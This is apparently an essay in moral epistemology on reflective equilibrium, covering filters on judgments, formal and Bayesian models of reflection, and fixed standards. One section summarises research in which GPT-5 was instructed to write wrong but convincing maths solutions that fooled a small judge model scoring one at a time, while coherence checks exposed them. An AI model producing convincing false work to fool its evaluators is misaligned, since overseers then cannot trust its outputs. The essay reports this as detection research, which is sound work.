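Daniels noticed that one could accuse Rawls of begging moral questions by excluding judgments we make when we are upset. Someone who thinks that anger or compassion helps us see wrongs will not regard calm as a neutral requirement. Requiring calm would also exclude much of Kass's evidence before the argument about cloning began. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, add that people sometimes feel an injustice before they have the concepts to describe it, and that calm reflection might lead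 them to overlook it.

The confidence condition has a similar problem. Rechnitzer and Schmidt take an example from Sem de Maagt. When most people regarded homosexuality as a sin, someone who disagreed may well have been hesitant. The condition would then have excluded the judgment that we now think was right.

Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, objects to the same condition with an example about two principles, P and Q, which give different verdicts on the same ten cases. Simplifying slightly, suppose that someone leans towards P's verdict in nine cases and is certain of Q's verdict in the tenth. Let c be her confidence in each of the nine, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that we can simply add. Then P scores 9c and Q scores 1, so P does better if

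9c > 1, that is, if c > 1/9.

With c = 0.3, P wins by 2.7 to 1. But if a filter removes every judgment below 0.5, Q wins by 1 to 0. Knight grants that one certainty could outweigh nine hesitant judgments. His complaint is that the filter settles the matter before the person has weighed them. (Adding up confidence is a standard of evidence too, and someone might reject it.)

Disinterest is easier to defend, since one could argue that a judgment that merely serves the judge's interests is not a moral judgment at all. Rechnitzer and Schmidt point out that requiring disinterest would not bias the inquiry towards Rawls's own theory, because utilitarians also believe in impartiality. It does seem to count against an ethical egoist, who thinks each person ought to pursue her own interests. The condition is also a problem for victims of injustice. A person of colour who judges that skin colour should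 not reduce anyone's claim to consideration stands to gain if others agree. On a charitable reading of Rawls, her judgment passes as long as she would still endorse it if it did not affect her. Even so, Rechnitzer and Schmidt ask why "I am being treated unfairly here" should have to pass that test before it counts at all.

### Filters as entry conditions

Filters can still be useful despite these objections. Their conditions pick out familiar sources of error, and a judgment that comes from self-interest makes any position that includes it less credible. Filters also save time. A hospital ethics committee that has to decide within an hour cannot examine every reaction of its members, and may do better to ignore those that come from panic or a conflict of interest. Rechnitzer and Schmidt concede that a filter might be worth having in such a case, but they doubt that moral philosophers often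 have to decide so quickly.

A defender of filters can also drop the ones that work badly. Knight rejects the confidence condition but keeps the others, and excludes judgments that rest on bad reasoning or factual error. Rawls also changed his filters. In 1950 and 1951 he accepted only the judgments of "competent" moral judges, meaning any adult of intellectual integrity with some basic education. By 1971 he no longer stated that condition.

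So entry conditions can be revised, but the method of revision matters. Schmidt imagines Rawls defending his filters to colleagues who doubt them. Rawls would have to weigh the considerations for and against the filters, and he could not fairly apply them while doing so. If the colleagues were angry about the exclusion of angry judgments, he could not dismiss their complaint just because they were angry. He would need to use a version of reflective equilibrium without the filters, and if the filters survived, he could use them in later inquiries. On this view, a filter is a standard derived from an unfiltered process of reflection.

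### Filters as claims to adjust with the rest

Other philosophers treat the filters as open to revision from the start. Kenneth Walden, in a 2013 defence of reflective equilibrium, argued that before an inquiry begins we can say hardly anything substantive about what its data, methods or goals should be. He thought that the right criteria depend on the subject and that we discover them as we go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this even to consistency, so that we would decide what counts as consistent while considering all the relevant theories. Walden concluded that the method has no positive description ("reflective equilibrium is what it isn't") and is just ordinary thinking without prior commitments about data, methods or goals.

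Schmidt agrees with most of this but finds a purely negative description unsatisfactory. He asks why we may accept Walden's denials before inquiry if we may not accept any positive claim. He also thinks a method should guide people, and that a list of things to avoid tells them very little about what to do.

Elgin describes the process more positively, as bringing an "account" into equilibrium. An account contains beliefs about a subject together with the methods, standards and goals of the inquiry. Baumberger and Brun illustrate this in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* with a theorist who wants to know which preferences are rational. She judges that it is irrational to prefer apples to prunes, prunes to pears and pears to apples. She also values numerical precision, and she has a background theory about when intuitions regarding preferences are untrustworthy. If her theory becomes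 unmanageable, she may decide that simple principles matter more than precision. Later she may ask why simplicity should count in a theory's favour, and she would answer by the same process, with simplicity now as the subject. She always treats some parts of her account as background while she works on others, but she can later examine any of them.

Beisbart and Brun apply the same idea to moral intuitions. They think a general account of justification should not specify which intuitions are reliable, because the answer depends partly on empirical facts. They compare this with reliabilists, who hold that justified beliefs are those that come from reliable processes but don't have to list the processes. The inquirer uses a theory of intuition as a background theory to decide which judgments to keep. They allow that someone might even end up discounting *all* her specific moral convictions,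 because she is more strongly committed to the idea that they come from prejudice and upbringing.

This approach has an important advantage over entry conditions. If Anna never admits angry judgments, she cannot find out whether they would have fitted her final theory better than her calm ones did. If she admits them along with the reasons for distrusting anger, she can still reject them, but she can also discover that the reasons were bad. Rechnitzer and Schmidt similarly argue that including the arguments for a filter achieves everything the filter would, with less risk of losing something valuable.

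The disadvantage is that a person whose judgments are mostly prejudice may use them to assess her theory of intuition too. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, among others, think only judgments with some independent claim to be reasonable should enter the process. Beisbart and Brun reply that people can usually tell to some extent which of their judgments are credible, and that anyone who isn't a sceptic has to assume this. The assumption is easy to accept for eyesight, which we can check in many ways, but in ethics it is much closer to what is in dispute.

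### Does the method exclude anything?

If every criterion is open to revision, reflective equilibrium may seem to amount to considering all the reasons and then believing whatever seems best. Richard Foley, Timothy Williamson and Singer have made versions of this complaint, and Singer called the wide version of the method "close to vacuous". If he objects that intuitions are unreliable, the method's defenders add his objection to the considerations to be weighed.

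Williamson's version seems the most serious. Edward (2022), in *Is reflective equilibrium a philosophical method?*, quotes his comparison with a description of science as the mutual adjustment of theory and observation that uses "observation" for any judgment about a particular case and leaves out perception. Nobody could tell from such a description whether science is a good way of finding things out. Williamson thinks descriptions of reflective equilibrium have the same defect until they explain what kind of evidence intuitions provide. Edward sketches a possible reply without endorsing it. On this reply, the description is deliberately incomplete so that people with different theories of moral intuition can all use it, each adding her own. This explains the omission, but someone who wants to know whether to trust her intuitions still has to look elsewhere.

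T. M. Scanlon, a prominent defender of the method, accepts that the charge of emptiness is "largely correct", but replies that the method still rules out some views because it requires judgments of every kind to be considered on equal terms. Nobody may decide in advance that one class of judgments is justified on some other basis, or that a class of considered judgments should be left out. Beisbart and Brun likewise point out that practically every version of the method excludes starting points that are beyond doubt. Singer himself describes some basic moral principles as "rational intuitions". He could begin reflective equilibrium with those principles, but he could not exempt them from revision. Schmidt's example of an excluded approach is Wolfgang Kuhlmann's attempt to ground ethics in presuppositions that supposedly nobody who argues can deny.

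More specific versions of reflective equilibrium exclude more. Beisbart and Brun do not allow someone to reach equilibrium by picking any theory and changing all her judgments to match, because that may change the subject. For example, a theory on which promises have no normative force at all would hardly be a theory of promises. She also cannot just declare a consistent set of her opinions a theory. Her principles must have some further virtue, such as covering many cases simply.

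These replies show that the method has some content, but it restricts how people hold their standards much more than which standards they hold. Kass treated revulsion as only prima facie evidence, so he and Anna could both follow the method and keep disagreeing about disgust. The method would exclude Kass only if he refused to let anything count against revulsion.

### Can reflective equilibrium justify itself?

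In *Why Reflective Equilibrium?*, Eng (2014) asks whether reflective equilibrium can justify choosing reflective equilibrium, a question he thinks earlier discussions of Rawls missed. He considers a method "of little worth" if its users simply postulate it. He thinks any justification they offer should either apply consistently to itself or belong to a wider position that does. He doubts that Rawls can meet this demand within the framework of *A Theory of Justice*, and compares Rawls's approach with Kant's "transcendental deduction" to see whether either can. The last of Eng's three articles on the question is subtitled *Reflective Equilibrium as a Heuristic Tool*.

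Schmidt thinks reflective equilibrium has to justify itself, and that this is acceptable. His argument depends on separating the method's optional parts from its necessary ones. A part is optional if we could justify it by using a version of the method that lacks it. The optional parts include Rawls's filters, Daniels's independence constraint, and even Elgin's view that all our convictions start out with some credibility. Removing every optional part leaves four rules.

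In reflective equilibrium, an inquirer starts from what they believe, together with any hypotheses they think worth considering. They treat every belief that enters or results from the process as revisable. As far as time allows, they look for everything that would foreseeably change the outcome, and they resolve conflicts by comparing whole systems of belief. They then adopt the system that is most plausible as a whole, given how their beliefs bear on each other and how strongly they hold them.

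Schmidt thinks there is no simpler version of the method that could justify these rules. If we used some other method to justify them, we would ultimately be relying on that method, which would need justification too. So the minimal version has to pass its own test. Schmidt denies that this simply begs the question, because the test requires us to consider every relevant criticism of the method, and the method could fail.

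Passing its own test usually does little to support a method. The rule of believing whatever one's grandmother believes passes as long as she approves of it. Schmidt's rules do better because anyone's criticism can count against them. But it is hard to see how someone could give them up for failing their own test without relying on them. Suppose that after wide reflection Anna concludes that reflection makes people's moral beliefs worse. Under the method, she should then stop using it, so it has become self-undermining. Yet her reason for stopping is that this conclusion belongs to the most plausible overall view she can find, which is what the final rule requires her to look for. Scientists who gave up Laudan's principle (R1) because of its poor track record would likewise be relying on it.

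Schmidt's method therefore keeps three requirements through every revision it permits: treating beliefs as revisable, looking widely, and choosing the most plausible whole. The first applies even to beliefs about necessary truths, because a person can be wrong about which truths are necessary. Anna could become convinced through the method that some moral principle is beyond all revision, but if she then treated it as unrevisable, she would no longer be following the method.

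The requirement to choose the most plausible whole is vague. Most accounts of reflective equilibrium appeal to coherence here, but Schmidt prefers plausibility, partly because every formal measure of coherence has run into problems, and partly because he sees no reason to accept a more coherent system that one finds less plausible on reflection. He doesn't define "plausible", and only suggests that it is the degree to which a person thinks a system true, given all her beliefs and the relations between them. As her beliefs change, so does what she finds plausible, and two people can follow the rule while giving disgust opposite weights. Kuhn's permanent values survived scientific revolutions partly because he stated them so vaguely, and this rule seems to survive changes in belief partly for the same reason.

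Anyone who builds a computer model of reflective equilibrium has to define plausibility. When Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Brun built a formal model of the method, they had to give numerical weights to the qualities they wanted in a good position, and they set those weights outside the process of adjustment. Schmidt would treat the weights as further beliefs to adjust.

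## What do formal models of moral reflection change, and what do they keep fixed?

Every rule in a formal model of reflection is explicit, so we can check which rules ever change, whereas in an informal account a standard can stay in place without anyone noticing. The simplest such model uses only Bayes' rule.

### Learning how far to trust disgust

Suppose that Anna, before she read any psychology, was already unsure how far to trust her disgust. She considers two hypotheses. According to the first, disgust is a reliable sign of wrongness, occurring in 80% of wrong cases and 20% of harmless ones. According to the second it is uninformative, occurring in 50% of both. She is 90% sure of the first. To find out what one reaction to a new practice is worth, she averages over the two hypotheses:

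P(disgust | wrong) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

P(disgust | harmless) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23

The ratio is 0.77/0.23, so her disgust multiplies the odds that the practice is wrong by about 3.3.

Anna then goes through six cases that she is sure are harmless, such as the nurse changing soiled sheets, and finds that four of them disgust her. If disgust is reliable, the probability of that pattern of reactions is 0.2⁴ × 0.8² = 0.001024. If it is uninformative, the probability is 0.5⁶ = 0.015625, which is about 15 times higher. Her odds on reliability were 9 to 1, and they become

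9 × (0.001024 / 0.015625) ≈ 0.59,

which is a probability of about 37%. Averaging again with 0.37 and 0.63 in place of 0.9 and 0.1 gives likelihoods of about 0.61 and 0.39. The multiplier is now about 1.6. A reaction that used to more than triple the odds of wrongness now raises them by a little more than half.

Anna has revised a standard of evidence for a reason, but she did not change the two hypotheses, the 90% she started with, Bayes' rule, or her verdict that the six cases are harmless.

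The result depends a good deal on her starting probability. If she had begun 99% sure that disgust was reliable, the same six cases would have left her 87% sure, with a multiplier of about 3.2. The result also depends on which hypotheses she considers. With only these two, the multiplier always lies between 1 and 4, so no evidence could persuade her that disgust is a sign of harmlessness, or that it responds to the risk of infection.

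The result depends mostly on the verdicts. Someone with the same feelings as Anna might think that the four disgusting acts are wrong and the other two harmless. If disgust is reliable, that pattern has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, and his trust in disgust rises from 90% to 99%. Anna's trust falls, although she uses the same hypotheses and the same rule. A third person, who thinks each of the six cases equally likely to be wrong or harmless, learns nothing about disgust, since both hypotheses then imply that it will occur half the time.

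### A model of mutual adjustment

Anna's calculation leaves out most of what happens in reflective equilibrium, because she never changes her mind about a case. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a model in which an agent can revise both her judgments and her principles. The model has a fixed list of sentences about a topic, including their negations, and fixed rules for which sentences imply which. An agent's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. They may be inconsistent, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list, and the theory's content is everything that follows from them.

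The agent starts with some initial commitments. She picks the theory that scores best given those commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and continues in turn until neither step changes anything. The score is

Z = wA × account + wS × systematicity + wF × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. Account measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness measures how much of the initial commitments the agent has kept.

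Each measure has the form 1 − x², where x is a distance from the ideal:

- For account, x adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for each implication that the agent has not accepted, and divides the total by the number of sentences (counting a sentence and its negation as one).
- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content.
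- For faithfulness, x is the number of initial commitments that she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences.

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) gives a small example using four sentences from the debate over trolley cases. Three are verdicts about particular cases: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters, a bystander may divert the trolley, and a bystander must not push the man off the bridge. The fourth is a general principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies the verdicts about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley.

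The agent starts with the three verdicts. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she adopts the general principle and reverses her verdict on diverting. If we move most of the weight on systematicity to faithfulness, making the weights 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, she instead keeps all three verdicts as separate principles and rejects the general one. The scores of the two end states are as follows.

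| End state | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z with 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Z with 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General principle, verdict on diverting reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 | 0.975 |
| Three separate verdicts, general principle rejected | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.988 |

The loss is 0.0625 × wF in the first state and 0.25 × wS in the second, so the agent does better to keep her verdict on diverting if wF is more than four times wS. This comparison uses no facts about trolleys, judges or bystanders.

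Critics of reflective equilibrium have complained that the method is too conservative, and its defenders have said that it tends to remove inconsistencies. Beisbart and colleagues point out that both claims depend on the weights, so they think much of the debate was premature. They also prove that the process always stops and that no step lowers the score, which they describe as progress. But they measure progress by that same score, and the proof applies equally to an agent who puts all the weight on faithfulness and never gives up any of her opinions.

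The model keeps the list of sentences, the implications, the weights, and the formulas (including the squares and the 0.3) fixed throughout. Background theories can enter only through the implications, so the agent cannot revise them. Every commitment counts equally, though the authors say different strengths would be easy to add.

Putting sentences about standards on the list would let the agent change her opinions about standards, but not the standards she follows. For example, if the list included "simpler moral theories are more likely to be true", she might come to reject that sentence, but wS would still be 0.35 and she would go on choosing simple theories.

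### Starting from different views

Freivogel used the model to find out how often reflection leads to a single outcome. He randomly generated 13,000 artificial topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments connecting them, and gave each topic two random sets of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 starting points. He counted only full equilibria, in which the final state has the highest possible score and the commitments match the theory's content exactly.

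About half the starting points (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 (77%) led to only one. The others led to several because the model chooses at random when two options tie. So even one person, starting from the same opinions and weights, may reach different equilibria. Agents with different starting views agreed much less often. In 2,444 of the pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) it was the same one.

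Reflection brought the agents closer together. The share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% to 31%. Freivogel also ran 30 topics from every possible starting point. In a typical topic, about 870 different sets of initial commitments led to full equilibria, but they ended in only about 22 different sets. He takes this as a reply to critics who think the method can justify anything. But in all 30 topics, every sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and its negation in another, so although the method rules out most combinations of opinions, it doesn't rule out any single opinion.

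Freivogel attributes the increase in agreement to systematicity, and giving it more weight in further simulations made compatible outcomes more common. These results matter for disputes like the one between Anna and Kass. Freivogel's agents all share the same weights and accept the same implications, so they disagree only about the topic, not about what counts as evidence. Nearly three quarters of such pairs still reach different outcomes, which is discouraging, although randomly generated opinions probably have less in common than two real people's opinions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model and also found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

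### Accepting the most probable theory

In *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (2024), the philosopher Finnur Dellsén brings reflective equilibrium closer to Anna's calculation by treating a person's judgments as credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A firm conviction can then count for more than a hunch. He distinguishes believing a claim to some degree from accepting it, which roughly means being prepared to use it as a premise. A comprehensive theory answers every question that matters in the context. Someone is in reflective equilibrium if her credences obey the laws of probability and she accepts exactly what follows from the comprehensive theory she finds most probable. Dellsén shows that the claims she accepts are then consistent and that she is prepared to accept whatever follows from them.

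No weights appear in this account. Someone who favours simple theories can express that by giving them higher credences, which she may later change. But something else takes over part of the weights' role. Suppose that two questions matter to Anna, whether disgust is evidence of wrongness and whether cloning is wrong, and that her credences are

- disgust is evidence and cloning is wrong: 0.4
- disgust is not evidence and cloning is wrong: 0.3
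- disgust is not evidence and cloning is permissible: 0.3.

The first theory is the most probable, so she accepts that disgust is evidence, although her credence in that is only 0.4. If only the question about disgust had mattered, she would have accepted that disgust is not evidence, with a credence of 0.6. Her standard depends on which questions are on the list, and the definition takes the list as given.

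Dellsén describes only the end state and deliberately leaves open how anyone should reach it. If Anna reaches it by Bayes' rule, her credences after any evidence depend on the ones she had before it. So when she lost trust in disgust, she was working out what her original credences already implied about someone who learns that four of six disgusting cases are harmless.

### Coherence in language models

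These models have at most a few sentences or hypotheses. A much larger version of the same idea comes from work on language models, which can sometimes become more accurate without anyone giving them new correct answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain several such methods as searches for the most coherent set of answers, and they present their theory partly as a formal account of reflective equilibrium. For answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on to a list of questions,

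coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

The probabilities come from a *prior*, usually a language model trained to predict a huge body of text. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set of answers.

The most coherent set of answers may include some that are not the most popular individually. In an example from the paper, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the rest divide equally among four combinations without mayonnaise, at 17.5% each. Mustard is more popular on burgers than mayonnaise (35% against 30%), but mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination. The language model searches for such combinations by repeatedly taking one question and answering it again given its current answers to the others. A debate in which two copies of a model revise their cases in response to each other is a search of this kind with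 only two questions.

The main theorem concerns methods that learn from some correct answers while penalising sets of answers that are improbable under a prior. Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They recommend a pretrained language model as the prior because it is the closest approximation available. They note that the bound concerns the worst outcomes, so a method with the best bound may still perform worse than others in typical cases. They also note that they did not test their method against rivals.

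Their clearest experimental result is in school mathematics. A model with a billion parameters answered 100 word problems and revised its answers over 40 rounds. Averaged over 100 runs, its accuracy on those problems rose from 23% to between 40% and 45%, depending on the settings. On 200 other problems not used in the revision, accuracy rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote solutions to advanced mathematics problems, with instructions to make some of them wrong but convincing, and an even smaller model scored them. The deceptive solutions scored higher when the small model judged them one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how well related solutions fitted together.

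So checking coherence can reveal errors that a judge misses when looking at each answer alone. In mathematics, the researchers used an answer key to check that accuracy had risen. They had no key for open-ended research questions, so they compared the coherence of answers from eight language models with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. The two agreed better as the scoring model got larger, provided it was a pretrained model without chat training. This is weak evidence about truth, since it comes from eight models and the ratings measure what people like.

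In another of their experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku revised its answers to twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose the set-up in which this effect was clearest and measured style, not correctness. Still, the answers became more coherent because they shared a tone, which can happen without any gain in accuracy. Moral judgments could likewise become more coherent by sharing an attitude, such as indignation or indulgence, that has nothing to do with whether they are right.

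Qiu and colleagues state that the search can succeed only if the true set of answers is more coherent under the prior than an average set. Otherwise, the search may settle on answers that fit together but are false. We can test this condition in mathematics by looking up the answers, but in ethics we face the problem of the criterion again.

They are nevertheless optimistic about ethics. They say that people almost always exposed mistaken ideologies, such as the defence of slavery, by finding them incoherent with something new, such as the idea of universal human rights. But a slaveholder who saw the conflict could have removed it by denying that the rights were universal. Coherence favours whichever repair is more probable under the prior, and a prior learned from the writings of a slaveholding society might make the slaveholder's repair the more probable one.

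The prior is therefore the part that this method keeps fixed. As in Anna's case, some standards can still change. Once a language model has answered that disgust is unreliable, a different answer about cloning may become more probable. But the probabilities of whole sets of answers do not change. The researchers note that one can pursue other goals by replacing the prior, for example with a model of what people find easy to understand, or one that developers have already trained to behave well. Replacing the prior changes what counts as a good set of answers, but the person running the search makes that change.

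### What happens if the weights are learned?

If the weights are to be adjustable, as Schmidt would want, the agent in the 2021 model needs some test of whether weights are good other than the score they give her. If she could choose whichever weights gave her the highest score, she could put all the weight on faithfulness, keep every initial commitment, and score a perfect 1.

Beisbart and colleagues mention the possibility of looking for weights that produce the most plausible results and fit what defenders of reflective equilibrium have expected of it. Freivogel similarly searched for combinations of weights that led to full equilibria, and arrived at 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Both approaches let the weights vary but keep the test for choosing them fixed. We will favour faithfulness if we test weights by whether the agent still thinks the bystander may divert the trolley, and systematicity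 if we test them by whether she finds a single principle.

Beisbart and Brun suggest a less hierarchical picture, in which theories about the reliability of intuitions also need justification by reflective equilibrium, ideally together with the judgments they are used to assess. A model could represent this by letting the sentences an agent accepts in one round determine the weights for the next. No particular weights would then have to last, but the model would still need a rule for turning accepted sentences into weights. Whether some lasting rule is unavoidable is too general a question for these models to settle. The agent might also never stop revising, because the proof that the process stops relies on using the same score in every round. For example, a preference for simplicity could lead her to a theory on which she should value faithfulness, and valuing faithfulness could lead her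 back to her old judgments and her old preference.

In the Bayesian case, an extra level can add nothing. Suppose Anna is unsure whether to start with 90% trust in disgust or 50%, and gives each option a probability of one half. Her overall trust is then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, and the six cases reduce it to 13%. She would have got the same result by starting at 70%. Her even split between the two options is now fixed, as the 90% was before.

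Evidence helps more. After six cases, Anna's trust was 37% if she started at 90% and 87% if she started at 99%. If the pattern continued through 18 harmless cases, with disgust in 12 of them, her trust would fall to 0.3% or 2.7%. By then it would hardly matter which starting point she chose, although the calculation would still include it. But more such cases will not supply a hypothesis that she left out, and she still needs an independent verdict on each case.

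## Must some standard stay fixed while the others change?

If an agent's beliefs determine the weights she uses in reflection, she still needs a rule for getting from beliefs to weights. If her beliefs determine that rule too, she needs another. Some philosophers argue, without relying on the details of any model, that this regress has to end in a rule she could never have reason to replace.

### A rule that recommends its rival

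Let R be a fundamental standard of evidence for some person, so that no other standard governs when she applies it.

1. Suppose that R, given evidence e, requires her to follow a different rule, R\*.
2. Suppose that R and R\* disagree about e. R requires her to believe p, and R\* requires her not to.
3. To obey R given e, she has to believe p, because R requires it directly.
4. She also has to avoid believing p, because R requires her to follow R\*.
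5. She can't do both, so R gives her conflicting instructions.
6. So a fundamental rule that never gives conflicting instructions never recommends replacing itself with a rule that disagrees with it about the evidence at hand.

Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, illustrates the conflict with consumer magazines. Suppose *Consumer Reports* advises readers to buy only toaster X and to follow *Smart Shopper*, which advises them to buy only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of this advice. A reader with a wider rule, such as "trust whichever magazine tests more toasters", can use it to choose between the magazines, and may sensibly stop following *Consumer Reports* because it recommends *Smart Shopper*. The argument is about someone who has no wider rule.

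### Methods that rate themselves best

Elga borrowed the magazines from David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), which used them to make a point about learning from experience. For Lewis, an inductive method is a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly one believes things. One can use such a method to estimate any quantity, including the accuracy of inductive methods. A method is *immodest* if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate.

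Lewis applied this to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. To predict the colour of the next ball from an urn of red and black balls, take the balls drawn so far, add λ imaginary balls, half of each colour, and use the proportion of red in the enlarged sample. A larger λ means learning more cautiously. If 6 of the first 8 balls were red, the probability that the next one is red is

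(6 + λ/2) / (8 + λ),

which is 0.75 for λ = 0, 0.70 for λ = 2 and 0.60 for λ = 12.

Suppose we measure a prediction's error by its squared distance from the truth, counting red as 1 and black as 0. Someone who uses λ = 2 expects a prediction of x to have an error of 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x². The table gives the errors that users of the three methods would expect.

| Method used to make the estimate | Expected error of λ = 0 | Expected error of λ = 2 | Expected error of λ = 12 |
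|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1900 | 0.2100 |
| λ = 2 | 0.2125 | 0.2100 | 0.2200 |
| λ = 12 | 0.2625 | 0.2500 | 0.2400 |

In each row, the method that produced the row has the smallest error. All three methods are immodest, so their users have no reason to switch and can't settle their disagreement by comparing these estimates.

This depends on squaring the errors. If we use the plain distance instead, someone who uses λ = 2 expects an error of 0.42 from her own method and 0.40 from λ = 0. Lewis thinks that if she trusts her method and wants accuracy, she should switch to the one it recommends. If the new method also recommends a rival, she should switch again, and she can stop only when she reaches an immodest one. He therefore treats immodesty as a necessary condition for stable trust. It is clearly not sufficient. Lewis repeats a story about a fortune-teller who looked into her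 crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

Lewis used one of Carnap's own measures of accuracy, which averages squared errors over many possible samples, and calculated that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given evidence. (*Lewis on immodest inductive models* disputes this result.) When all the balls so far have the same colour, the immodest method is λ = 0. Someone who uses it is certain, after seeing a single red ball, that the next one will be red. Lewis found this plainly unreasonable. He kept the demand for immodesty and proposed to change the measure of accuracy, look beyond Carnap's family, or both. He thought that avoiding such certainty was a rather good reason to reject the measure. He had judged it unreasonable without relying on any of the methods he was comparing, and he used that judgment to revise a standard.

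### Yielding to disagreement

Elga's main concern was what to do when a trusted adviser with the same evidence disagrees about a factual claim. On conciliatory views, one should move at least a little towards the adviser's opinion. Suppose that Anna is 80% confident that disgust mainly responds to the risk of infection, and an equally well-informed friend is 20% confident. If Anna's rule is to split the difference, she should end up at 50%.

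But her friend also thinks that people should keep their own view in such cases. If Anna splits the difference on that question too, she might settle on 65%, halfway between the 50% her own rule gives and the 80% her friend's rule would let her keep. Her rule therefore gives 50% when she applies it only to disgust, and 65% when she applies it to itself first.

Elga concludes that unrestricted conciliatory views are false. He defends a partly conciliatory view, on which one should yield about many matters but not about how to respond to disagreement. He answers the charge that this exception is arbitrary by arguing that any consistent fundamental rule "must be dogmatic with respect to its own correctness". For example, editors who recommend toasters present their recommendations as good, so they cannot consistently say that a rival's contrary recommendations are better.

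In *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?*, Bradley (2019) objects that a magazine editor who knows that a rival has a larger budget and tests more products should tell readers to prefer the rival. Elga could answer that a magazine's advice is not fundamental, but Bradley thinks no simple rule about disagreement is fundamental either. He also quotes David Christensen, who objects to exempting such rules because it is hard to see why someone who is only moderately reliable when thinking about philosophy should be immune from error on this one topic.

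Bradley himself thinks that all simple rules have exceptions, including one for when a person rationally doubts that rationality requires following the rule. The only rule without exceptions would be an unwieldy and perhaps infinitely long "Uber-rule". Someone could still get misleading evidence against even that rule and rationally become less confident in it.

It seems that a person can doubt a rule even if the rule is consistent. The numbered argument is about what a rule requires her to do. To get from "I doubt my rule" to "I should stop following it", we need a further principle that rules out akrasia, which here means believing something while thinking that one should not believe it. Bradley points out that Elga assumes such a principle without stating it.

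### Mistakes about rationality

Michael Titelbaum's main premise in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015) is the Akratic Principle, under which it is never rational to have a belief or intention while also believing that rationality forbids it in one's situation.

Suppose that rationality requires Anna to believe p but permits her to think that believing p is forbidden. If she thinks so, she violates either the Akratic Principle by believing p or the requirement by not believing it. So no evidence could make it rational for her to think that a belief she ought to have is forbidden. Titelbaum extends this to the more general Fixed Point Thesis: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality."

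He also shows that exempting each rule from its own instructions is not enough. Suppose a reliable authority tells someone that either nobody should believe testimony or she has no hands. The rule "believe testimony unless it contradicts this rule" lets her accept the statement, because the either-or claim does not contradict the rule. She can see that she has hands, so she infers that nobody should believe testimony. Each of her rules keeps its own exemption, but together they undermine the one about testimony. The remedy, as Bradley reports it, is to make every rule exclude whatever contradicts *any* truth about what rationality requires.

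This keeps a great deal fixed, and many philosophers find it hard to believe. People can rationally make mistakes about almost any subject, and this one seems no different. According to *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, trying to solve the puzzle by ruling out such mistakes is "doomed to fail".

Even if Titelbaum's Fixed Point Thesis is right, only the *true* requirements of rationality stay fixed, whatever they are. The standards people actually hold remain open to revision. If Anna and Kass disagree about whether disgust is evidence, each can accept the thesis and accuse the other of violating it.

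In *Epistemology without metaphysics* (2009), Hartry Field thinks that standards of evidence are better or worse relative to goals, but not correct or incorrect. His view still leaves a kind of fixed point, because a person has no norm for changing the highest-level norm that guides her behaviour. She can evaluate that norm, and even disapprove of it, as some sceptics seem to disapprove of the methods they go on using. Field considers this highly undesirable but not incoherent.

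According to Fisher's *Revising Logic*, Field has also argued that we could not gather evidence against certain basic logical rules. We would presumably need those rules to work out what the evidence showed. The ban on believing contradictions looks especially secure, because people usually revise their standards when they notice a conflict. Someone who was content to believe both that disgust is evidence and that it isn't would have no reason to change anything. Logicians who accept a few contradictions, such as the one that arises from "this sentence is false", still treat most others as signs that something has gone wrong. So some ban of this kind may well stay fixed. But it does little to settle what counts as moral evidence, since Anna and Kass can both obey it.

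### What the argument leaves open

The argument from self-undermining rules does not apply to derived standards. A doctor can give up an unblinded test because of her more basic views about causes, without relying on the test itself to justify replacing it.

The argument also doesn't establish which standards are fundamental. Even if Anna once trusted disgust outright, a defender of fixed points can say that her fundamental rule was "disgust is evidence unless it turns out to respond to something else", which has not changed and contains no conflicting instructions. He can redescribe any reasoned change this way, so he can always say that some rule stayed fixed, but he can't say in advance which standards Anna will keep.

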